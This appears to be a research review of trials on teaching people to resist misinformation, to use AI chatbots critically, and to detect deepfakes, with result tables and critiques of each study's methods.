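In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 583 villages, with about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18, to one of two free courses. Students in roughly half of the villages took four 90-minute classes on misinformation over 14 weeks, while the rest learned conversational English. A state agency ran both courses in community libraries and gave certificates to students who finished. Students had signed up before the assignment without knowing the subject, so keener students could not choose the misinformation course.

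The classes covered common biases, how to check a source and how to decide whether a story is worth passing on. In the last session, one pupil played a parent who repeats a false claim at dinner, and another had to respond without being rude. Children there are not supposed to contradict their elders, so this was useful practice.

In the weeks after the course, interviewers read out eight statements about health, half of them true, and asked how accurate each was. Teachers had discussed only two of the eight. Students offered the course were 0.32 standard deviations better than the comparison group at telling true statements from false ones, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Among the false statements, the improvement ranged from 0.44 standard deviations for the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19 to 0.18 for the claim that mobile phone towers cause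 cancer.

Four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students. The advantage on health statements had fallen only slightly, to 0.26. The researchers also asked about political stories that had gone viral during India's 2024 election, a subject the classes had deliberately avoided, and the taught students led by 0.31. Their parents had also become better at judging health claims, by 0.27. This is unusually strong evidence that a course can teach a skill and not just a list of answers. However, different teachers, with different backgrounds, taught the two courses, so some of the effect may come from the teachers.

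Shorter lessons have generally done less. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested an hour of in-person training during India's 2019 election, in a trial with 1,224 participants, and found no effect. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021) found that a short video with personal feedback improved people's judgement of news in Pakistan by 0.076 standard deviations. That is about a quarter of the effect in Bihar.

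*Reducing Misinformation in a Polarized Context* (Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa, 2022) reports a trial in Côte d'Ivoire of a four-minute video about misinformation that a democracy organisation was already using. The country has fought two civil wars between north and south, and political rumours tend to favour one side. The researchers recruited 2,919 people aged 18 to 30 in Abidjan, the largest city. Half watched the video and half watched one about bank accounts and saving. Two to six weeks later, 1,891 of them judged 12 news stories online. On average they did about as well as someone guessing, and those who had seen the misinformation video did no better than the rest.

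Gottlieb and colleagues had expected this. They argue that people believe some false stories because the stories support their own group, and that teaching people to spot fakes doesn't address that reason. Some participants therefore also heard one of three recordings. Those who heard someone from the other group describe hardship became better at judging stories. Those who heard members of their own group discuss good experiences with the other group became slightly worse. A comedian's message about being a positive influence did not affect listeners' judgement.

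The researchers conclude that motivated belief was at work, but their results only partly support this. The recordings were meant to reduce hostility between the groups, but there was no sign that they did. The researchers also had not planned the analysis that best fits the theory. The finding about the video is more secure because they had predicted it.

Amar and colleagues think their course succeeded where others failed because its teaching was longer and repeated. They may be right, but the course also had specially recruited teachers, a trusted government partner and certificates, and the trial could not separate the effects of these features. In South Africa, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent people fact-checks over WhatsApp for six months. A one-sentence summary with a link improved their judgement at least as much as any of several podcasts. So a course may need to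 last for months, but each lesson could be short.

### Willingness to share

People can do harm by passing on a story they don't believe, perhaps because it is funny or might be true. *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022) gives the example of Iran, where dozens of people died after drinking methanol, supposedly because of a rumour that alcohol prevented coronavirus. The study therefore uses sharing as its main outcome, and compares any fall in the sharing of false cures with the fall in the sharing of true information.

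In Bihar, the course improved students' choices about what they would share by 0.21 standard deviations, about two-thirds of its effect on their judgement. In Côte d'Ivoire, the comedian's message made people less willing to share false stories, although it had not helped them to recognise them.

These are all answers to a survey question. Only about one in ten of the Bihar students owned a mobile phone, so for most of them the question about what they would forward was hypothetical. Even people who use social media every day may answer more responsibly in a survey than they behave in a family group chat, where a relative has sent the story and others have already reacted to it. In many of the HIV trials, reported condom use rose but infections did not fall, which is a good reason to be cautious about self-reported behaviour.

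### What people actually did

Amar and colleagues knew that Indian students are used to tests and might have learned to give the right answers, so they added two choices with consequences. Students entered a lottery in which they could pick a subscription to a serious newspaper or a popular entertainment magazine. They could also volunteer as "truth ambassadors" to help the local government correct rumours in a crisis. The interviewers described this role as demanding in time and effort.

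The course had no significant effect on these choices. However, most students in both groups gave the most desirable response, which left little room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence that the course failed to change behaviour. These choices are also very different from the behaviour that matters most, since a student could prefer the magazine and still take a snakebite victim to hospital.

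The researchers emphasise that boys' behaviour did improve. They suggest that girls in Bihar have less freedom to take on public roles or contradict others. That is plausible, and the Tanzanian girls were similarly unable to act on what they knew. But the difference between boys and girls on this measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the trial does not establish that the course changed boys' behaviour more than girls'.

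Other results on behaviour came from students' own accounts. Students who had been taught to judge claims said they had checked facts more often in the past two months. They also said they would rely less on traditional healers and home remedies for serious illness, and they rated vaccines as safer. The researchers wanted to find out how many students then got vaccinated, which would have been a strong measure, but they could not access the records.

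The gap between judgement and habit was even clearer with the South African fact-checks. People who received them, and who could earn small rewards for answering quizzes about them, became better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories that Africa Check had not covered. But they did not verify stories more often, and they got as much of their news from social media as before.

### Inoculation

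Inoculation, named after vaccination, means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. People see a weakened example of the technique and an explanation of how it works, and should then recognise it in other forms. For instance, a lesson might show a message claiming that poisoned flour is about to reach the shops, and explain that the writer wants readers to forward it while they are too frightened to think. They could then apply this lesson to a rumour about a bank or a vaccine. A correction published after a rumour has spread deals with only that rumour, and has to reach everyone who saw it.

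Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, tested this kind of teaching in an experiment with about 9,000 people in Kenya. Participants took either no course or one of three versions of a five-day text-message course, which covered emotional manipulation, misleading reasoning, or both. On average, the courses reduced people's stated willingness to share misinformation by 28% compared with no course. About two months later, 88% of that effect remained.

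The course on emotions worked best, even compared with the combined course, which covered more. It was the most effective against emotional posts and no worse than the others against posts that used bad reasoning. This may be because people often share things in a hurry, and a reminder to stop when a post makes them angry or afraid is easy to use, while knowing the name of a logical fallacy helps only if they have already slowed down.

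This trial was closer to ordinary life than most because people received the lessons on their own phones, but it still measured the outcome with survey answers. *Inoculation against misinformation*, the registration of what appears to be the same trial, describes how participants responded to social media posts in one survey, chose whether to sign up for a free course that "teaches you how to protect against misinformation", and responded to more posts afterwards. They knew what the course was for, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their real behaviour would be hard to check because outsiders cannot see what people forward on WhatsApp.

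The effect of inoculation may also depend on the audience. Amar and colleagues cite a trial by Harjani and colleagues that adapted inoculation for people who are mostly offline and found no effect. Results for lists of tips for spotting false news also varied by audience. According to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), such tips improved discernment in the United States and among highly educated people in India, but several weeks later the improvement was detectable only in the American group. According to the same review, people have to choose to take media literacy courses, so the courses may miss those who need them most, such as older people with little internet experience.

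### Doubting true news as well

A course can get people to reject false stories by making them doubt everything. In Bihar, students who took a course became much more sceptical of false statements, but also slightly more sceptical of true ones. Amar and colleagues argue that discernment still rose, because belief in false statements fell much further. They add that some extra doubt is reasonable in India, where well-known news channels broadcast video game footage as real combat during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan.

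Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how much of the news people see is false. Suppose a course reduces belief in false stories from 60% to 40%, and belief in true stories from 90% to 85%. In a test with ten stories of each kind, people would on average believe two fewer false stories and 0.5 fewer true ones, which is an improvement. But if only five of the next 100 stories they see are false, they would believe one fewer false story and almost five fewer true ones. The course might still be worthwhile if the false story would have led someone to drink methanol. Discernment scores don't show whether the trade is worthwhile, because they give true and false stories equal weight.

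The Bihar course did not clearly make students doubt true claims. Four months after it ended, taught students' belief in true health statements was only 0.06 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a difference that chance could explain, and they were still 0.33 standard deviations better at rejecting false ones. The true health statements were an easy test because they included some that almost everyone already believed, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that handwashing prevents infection. The true political stories were less familiar, and taught students believed them about as often as the comparison group did. The South African fact-checks also reduced belief in false stories without consistently affecting belief in true ones.

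Informed Health Choices carries a related risk, because most of its principles are reasons for doubt. In the Ugandan primary schools, taught children were less likely to say they were very sure that a claim was true. When a child said that a claim came from an expert, the only answer the researchers counted as consistent with the course was that the child was not very sure, because the reason behind the claim was not good. By that standard, a child who confidently believed a nurse's correct advice about treating diarrhoea had made a mistake. Experts can be wrong, but a 10-year-old usually has no better source. The diary from the secondary schools is more reassuring. Taught students were, if anything, more likely to give the advice of a health professional or researcher as a reason for their decision (14.4% compared with 8.5%), although the difference was not statistically significant.

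## Does AI literacy teaching change how people use AI?

In a few experiments, short lessons changed how people used AI, mostly on the same day or within a few days. Pupils questioned a chatbot's answers more often, and it was harder for an AI agent to talk adults into paying. The evidence is mixed on whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and none of the studies recorded whether anyone avoided harm.

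### A workshop in a French school

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who had taken a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. All were in grades 8 and 9, typically aged 13 to 15, at the same French school. The workshop explained how a language model produces text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised on problems unrelated to the later test, predicting whether a prompt (the question or instruction a user types) would get a good answer, trying it, and revising it if the answer fell short.

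Two days later, the pupils who had taken the workshop worked through six science problems with a chatbot. The other pupils did the same exercise without the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. For instance, a problem about why one pond had turned green might come with a prompt that asked only why ponds turn green. Pupils decided whether to use the prompt or write their own, judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

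| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete prompt as given | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a complete prompt as given | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The largest difference was in follow-up questions. Pupils who had been taught asked them about twice as often after starting with a poor prompt. They were also better at judging the chatbot's answers, but not clearly better at telling good prompts from bad ones. They accepted somewhat fewer of both, and their lead on a measure that counts both accepting bad prompts and rejecting good ones could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Their final answers were only about one point better, and both groups averaged little more than half marks even with a chatbot to use.

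Even these results are provisional. Classes were assigned to the workshop by timetable, so the two groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The analysis also did not account for similarities between classmates, and the difference in final scores (p = 0.04) might not be statistically significant if it had.

To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers never saw their conversations with the chatbot and relied on what pupils entered in a web questionnaire as they worked. This is better than asking them weeks later, but the data on follow-up questions is still partly self-reported, by pupils who had just learned that asking such questions is a good idea. The final answers don't have this weakness, and they showed a modest benefit.

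### Self-ratings and performance

The workshop had a clearer effect on what pupils did than on how they rated themselves and the technology. Before and after the workshop, pupils filled in a questionnaire about their trust in chatbots, how useful and easy to use they found them, and whether they knew the limits of ChatGPT. Their answers shifted slightly overall, but none of the six scores showed a statistically significant change after Clerc and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Across all 116 pupils, questionnaire scores had almost no relationship with performance on the science problems (a correlation of 0.01).

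The questionnaire asked more about attitudes than about literacy, and nobody had validated it for this age group, so a better one might have measured the effect more accurately. But a school that had used it to evaluate the two-hour workshop would have concluded that the workshop achieved almost nothing. In the Tanzanian HIV trial, the questionnaire results were more favorable than the blood test results. Here the questionnaire understated the effect, so evaluators can't correct self-reports by marking them down by a standard amount.

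People who consider themselves AI-literate may be worse at judging their own work. In Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, 246 people used ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study, but they overestimated their scores by four points. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their scores. A second study, which paid its 452 participants for judging their performance accurately, found the same pattern.

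This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because the literacy scale was itself a self-rating, and participants in the first study completed it after the problems. People who generally think well of their abilities, or who believed they had just done well, would tend to score high on both literacy and confidence, so the finding may reflect confidence more than knowledge. A test with right and wrong answers avoids this problem. Researchers at Monash University in Australia have built one called GLAT, and The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports their finding that university students overestimate their ability to use generative AI.

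However, people are not always overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) asked 704 people to estimate how many of six test questions they had answered correctly, and on average they guessed slightly too low, whether or not they had used AI. While using the AI, some had received feedback that encouraged them to think about their own understanding, but it did not make their estimates significantly more accurate.

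People also misjudge how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an average of 2.3% of participants predicted that they would use AI on five simple tasks. Among those who did the tasks, between 21% and 54% used it, with no sign that it saved them time or effort. A course that asked its graduates whether they still used a chatbot for easy work could therefore get a misleading answer.

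### Rejecting wrong answers and right ones

The French workshop mainly taught how to ask good questions. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether teaching stops people accepting wrong answers. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One group read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, which took about four minutes. The other read only a general introduction. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's solution, which was wrong in half of them.

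Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group. That difference could easily be chance. The trial was so small that its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the title overstates the result. The clearer effect was that taught pupils rejected more of the correct solutions, 37% compared with 19% in the other group (p = 0.025).

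How much this matters depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right nine times in ten, a pupil who behaved like the taught group would make the wrong choice about its advice 38% of the time, compared with 23% for one who behaved like the other group. As models improve, indiscriminate suspicion causes more wrong choices. But the experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because pupils who rejected a solution had to choose from four other answers. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts a correct answer can work through the problem and arrive at the same one, losing only time.

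Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments that found the opposite. In one, by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In the other, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The results may differ because those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust less than they trust ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning may also have worked because it told people when to be suspicious. A list of everything that can go wrong with ChatGPT doesn't help a pupil decide whether to trust its answer to a particular puzzle, much as the message that anyone can have HIV didn't help Kenyan girls choose between partners.

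Some users already trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT while they worked on quiz problems. Students ignored a correct suggestion and gave a wrong answer of their own in 46 attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion in 13. A lesson that only warned these students about hallucinations would have addressed the less common error.

Familiarity with AI does not reliably lead to better decisions either. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely as those who knew it very well to choose the treatment an AI recommended. But in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with AI experience were slightly less willing than others to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong (47.1% compared with 51.0%). Knowing the subject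 may help, but in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors still went wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI's verdict was wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay people.

If evaluators combine both kinds of error in one score, they can easily miss that one fell while the other rose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall recommendation. Others also saw explanations and a breakdown of the advice, and they made the appropriate choice more often (66.9% compared with 61.8%). But they simply trusted the AI more. They followed correct advice more often (77.4% compared with 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). The experiment changed the display and taught nothing, but a course that made people more trusting could also raise the combined score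 while leading them to accept more AI mistakes.

### Prompting lessons and exam marks

The French and Estonian pupils had help from AI throughout their tests, so those studies don't show what the pupils could do without it. Two university trials followed students to a final exam.

Xiao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming GenAI Policy to Prompting Instruction*, randomly assigned 979 students on an introductory programming course to one of four lessons on using AI as a tutor rather than a source of solutions. The shortest was a written reminder that took less than a minute. In the longest, which took about 37 minutes, students chose the parts of a good prompt, wrote their own prompts and received automatic feedback. Before and after the lesson, every student wrote a prompt to help an imaginary classmate who was stuck, and graders scored it from 0 to 1.

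Students who took the longest lesson improved from 0.23 to 0.74, then scored 0.47 six weeks later. Those who read the reminder went from 0.24 to 0.32, then 0.31. The longest lesson kept a clear advantage over the reminder, but that advantage had shrunk by more than half. The test also closely matched the lesson, since graders looked for the five components that the three longer lessons taught.

Better prompting did not lead to clearly better programming. Final exam marks did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.28). Students who wrote better prompts after the lesson got slightly higher marks, but they may have been stronger or more diligent students. The students who took the longest lesson did not report using such prompts more often than the others in the following weeks. The analysis covers only the 431 students (44% of those assigned) who completed every stage, and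 they were probably more conscientious than the rest.

Results from Chile were more encouraging. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built a chatbot from past materials for a demanding econometrics course and ran two randomised experiments with about 300 students. Before the midterm exam, some students received three emails encouraging them to use the chatbot. They were more likely to report using it, but their marks barely changed. Before the final exam, the students were randomised again, and some received three emails on how to use it. These told students to treat the chatbot as a tutor, make it reason step by step, have it set practice questions, and check its answers.

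The guidance raised final exam marks by 0.22 standard deviations and the pass rate by 12.8 percentage points, from 64.6%. Among business students, marks rose on the open questions but not on the multiple-choice ones. These effects are large for three emails, but they are less certain than they look, because the interval for the rise in marks runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. The study takes its title from the difference between the effects of guidance and simple encouragement, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

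It is also unclear whether the students did better because they understood AI better. The guided students used the chatbot more often, and the emails gave them ready-made prompts for generating practice questions. Extra practice with textbook questions might have helped them just as much. Gallegos had no record of the conversations, so the evidence that students used the chatbot more like a tutor comes from a survey. But the marks came from university records of a paper exam. No other trial of AI guidance described here found an improvement in something that mattered to the participants after the experiment ended.

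### Requests for money and questions about health

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested whether learning how AI works helps people resist persuasion by AI. About half of 274 American adults spent around 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers, and picked the reply that would earn the highest reward. They also saw how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. The others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to get each participant to donate to a children's charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or choose a hotel it was promoting.

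The odds that the agent would succeed were 42% lower among people who had taken the tutorial (odds ratio 0.58, 0.35–0.96). The request for money without a cause resembles a scam, and about a third of the untaught participants agreed to it. But participants knew they would not lose any money, and those who took the tutorial received the request within minutes of a lesson about manipulation. They may be less guarded in everyday life three months later.

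The tutorial also made people less likely to give to charity, so it seems to have taught them to resist requests more than to tell a charity from a scam. Fan and colleagues note that among those who did agree to pay, participants who took the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the scammer than those who didn't. Each group had only about 45 people per scenario, and fewer still agreed to pay, so this is weak evidence at most. Self-ratings again did not explain the results. Participants who took the tutorial rated their AI literacy higher, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade.

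A trial on health advice found a more selective effect. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, recruited 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university degree. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a short animation, look at images with the same messages, or see neither. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT low-risk questions, such as what a blood test measures, and riskier ones, such as whether to see a doctor about particular symptoms.

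| | Animation | Images | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Would ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |

After the lesson, people were warier of asking the risky questions but were not put off the safer ones, which the Estonian text failed to achieve. The lesson may have worked better because it told people which questions to avoid. But people were only reporting their intentions, just after a lesson that made the desired answer obvious. Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions, and people in the Kenyan worm project often did not.

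It is also unclear whether the change would improve anyone's health. A person who decides not to ask ChatGPT about chest pain is better off if they call a doctor, and may be worse off if they ask nobody. The messages described ChatGPT as it was in late 2023 and early 2024, and which questions are safe or risky to ask changes as the technology improves.

### Doctors and nurses

AI literacy courses for professionals can be much longer. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*. The doctors then diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in some of ChatGPT's suggestions.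 The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports average scores of 73.3% with the errors and 84.9% without, and says the errors affected three of the six cases.

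An AI's mistakes still misled doctors after 20 hours of training. But all 44 had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly, or much worse. The trial could have tested this at little extra cost by adding a third group, made up of untrained doctors who saw the same errors.

Evidence from nurses is weaker still. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian centre, where an AI system warns of patients who may be getting worse. Nurses who knew more about the legal rules on AI were much more likely to use the system according to procedure. Training in those rules had no clear relationship with correct use once the analysis adjusted for other differences. Careful nurses may both learn the rules and follow them, so the survey cannot show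 that teaching the rules would change practice.

Trials with office staff are also feasible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group that included training in prompting. Consultants worked on tasks within and beyond the AI's abilities, and the experiment measured the quality of their work and their reliance on the AI.

### What nobody has measured

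None of the teaching studies described here recorded money lost, a patient harmed or a costly mistake at work. The doctors' wrong diagnoses come closest to such harm, but the patients were fictional. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web for trials of AI literacy training, over-reliance and doctors' use of AI found none that measured harm to a real person. The searches did not cover AI companions, emotional dependence or office staff, so relevant trials may exist on those topics.

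Many randomised trials on AI in education test AI tools rather than lessons about AI. Stanford SCALE's *Impact* database listed 172 records of randomised trials on AI in education in December 2026, and the first five listed all tested tools, such as a tutoring system and a lesson-planning assistant.

Two registered trials should at least improve the evidence on behaviour. *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar, 2026) describes an experiment that aims to recruit up to 1,000 students and is due to end in December 2026. Some students watch a ten-minute video on using AI to support their own effort rather than replace it, and some of those also earn a bonus for good prompts. The researchers will ask students how often they paste in a question without trying it first, and check the logs to see how often they actually do. A closed-book exam will then test what they learned.

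The other trial has finished but has not posted results. *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned the classes of 480 vocational students in Chongqing, China, to work with or without AI, and with or without a step-by-step method for making decisions. The method's prompts got shorter over four weekly lessons. Five days after a first test, students had to make a new decision without the AI or the prompts. Those who had trained with AI later judged ten pieces of its advice, some sound and some containing errors or leaving out something important. To succeed, they had to treat the advice appropriately, reach a suitable decision and explain why, so accepting or rejecting all the advice would not earn a good score.

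Xiong registered the trial only after it had ended, which makes it harder to check that the main outcomes were chosen before anyone saw the data. Dropout also differed between the two groups that had used AI, each of which had 120 students. In the group taught the method, 114 students completed the test of AI advice, compared with 103 in the other group.

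## Does deepfake training protect people from being deceived?

Short lessons can teach people to spot more fake images, at least in a test straight afterwards. It is much less clear that they make people harder to deceive. The gains shrink when scores also count real images mistaken for fakes. A fake video can also sway people who know it is fake, and the visual clues that most lessons teach are disappearing as AI improves.

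### Five lessons compared

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, recruited 1,200 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of five short lessons or to none. Two of the lessons listed common errors in AI images, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and impossible shadows. One list used only text, and the other illustrated each error with an image, such as a saucer floating beneath a cup. The third lesson used the same images in a game where people had 30 seconds to click on each error. In the fourth, people practiced on ten images and got immediate feedback. The fifth was a paragraph on how AI learns to generate pictures.

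Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake. The analysis covers 1,112 people, of whom 764 judged another 15 images two weeks later.

| Lesson | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | Fakes caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 63.5% |
| Text tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 68.1% |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% | 80.0% | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 63.6% |
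| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 64.0% |

Illustrated tips raised the share of fakes that people caught by 13 percentage points, and text tips by 7.5. The other lessons made no clear difference. One of them, a paragraph on how AI makes images, was the closest of the five to a general AI literacy lesson, but a single paragraph is a weak test of that approach.

The 13-point gain that Geissler and colleagues describe as discernment counts only fakes. People who saw the illustrated tips also recognised 4 points fewer of the real images. Averaging the two rates gives about 77% with the tips and 73% without, so discernment improved by about 4.5 points. The researchers conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their tests were inconclusive. For the illustrated tips, the interval runs from about 9 points worse at recognising real images to 1 point better.

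A second experiment, with 561 people and an analysis plan registered in advance, was more encouraging. People who saw the illustrated tips caught 81.1% of fakes, while people who had no lesson caught 68.5%, and the two groups recognised real images about equally often. The game also helped people catch fakes this time, but the share of real images they recognised fell from 83.3% to 74.8%, which cancelled out nearly all the benefit.

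The two experiments also had different results for how long the effect lasts. After two weeks, people who had seen the illustrated tips were ahead by 5 points in the first experiment, which could be due to chance, and by almost 9 points in the second, which was statistically significant. Few other researchers have tested whether the effect lasts. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from before 2024 and found that none of the experiments had followed up with participants.

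Recognising a fake can also stop someone from spreading it. In the first experiment, people who saw the illustrated tips said they would share 6% of the fakes they had recognised, compared with 15% in the group without a lesson. But both groups said they would share nearly a quarter of the fakes they took for real. The second experiment found no significant effect on sharing.

### Why a warning alone does little

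A warning gives people a reason to look for a fake but doesn't explain how to find one. An early British experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), found that warnings were little help. The researchers showed 1,093 people five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. When all five were real, 34.1% of viewers said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% when one was a deepfake.

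Another group watched the set containing the deepfake after being told that at least one of the five videos was fake. The warning made people suspicious, but most could not identify the fake. Only 21.6% chose the deepfake and nothing else, and 45% accused more than one video. This was a demanding test because viewers had to be right about all five videos. Someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 12% of the time (0.65⁵). The words "at least one" may also have encouraged people to accuse several. Among viewers who chose a single video, 39% chose the right one, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

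Practical tips should help more than a warning, and in one direct comparison they did. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, gave Americans a warning, tips on spotting deepfakes, or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips improved detection and made people feel more AI-literate, and video increased that feeling most. A week later, accuracy was still high in all the groups, so it is unclear how much of the tips' advantage remained. In some groups, people's ratings of their own AI literacy had fallen even though their accuracy had not, another sign that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

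Tips do not always help, and deepfake detection seems harder to teach for video than for still images. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) gave a brief lesson to some of 1,361 people in Switzerland and then showed them ten-second clips. The lesson had no direct effect. But *Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load* found that an infographic improved accuracy among 229 people who watched 12 political videos.

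### Influence that survives a warning

Detection training relies on people disregarding a video once they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments. In the second, 275 Americans read about a fictional local official and watched a one-minute hidden-camera video from a bar, in which he seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with a different face. In a control version, noise from a slot machine hid the confession.

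Before watching the video, some people read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that this video had been identified as a deepfake, even when it was real. The table shows how many judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
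| Confession hidden | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning cut the deepfake's influence by almost half, but far more people still held the confession against Carter than in the control group. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had received a warning and then said the video was fake. Of these, 45% still relied on the video to judge him guilty. The figure was 54% in the first experiment and 50% in the third, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

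These results may exaggerate the problem, because Carter is fictional. Film viewers can conclude that a character committed a crime while knowing that the story is fiction, and participants may similarly have treated the video as a clue to the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

A larger study found the same pattern. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning reduced their belief in his guilt, but they still thought him guiltier than did people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness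 had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this information removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Some of the remaining suspicion was reasonable, since the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false". Spearing and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that people who reject the accusation no longer know who was driving and may prefer a doubtful answer to none. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another explanation, such as news that the police have identified a different driver.

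In a study reported by Petrova (2026) in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, fake videos reduced support for real politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. But the damage need not be permanent. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers used homemade deepfakes to give people false memories of political scandals, then explained the deception. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on their beliefs or memories. The deepfakes were also no more consistently effective than the same story in plain text.

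Detection training can at best help a viewer as much as a correct warning that they believe. It is therefore likely to change what people believe about a politician or a neighbour less than it changes their test scores.

### Doubt about real videos

People who read Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning were no more likely to think that the video was fake, but they became less sure that Carter was guilty, even when the video was real. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of his guilt after the real video fell from 2.18 to 1.49. The specific warning also made people doubt the real confession. A politician caught on camera could exploit this doubt by calling the recording a deepfake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes.

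Detection training can have a similar drawback. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, some of the 184 participants had a short training session. Afterwards, they were about 3 points more accurate overall than the untrained group, but worse at recognising real faces.

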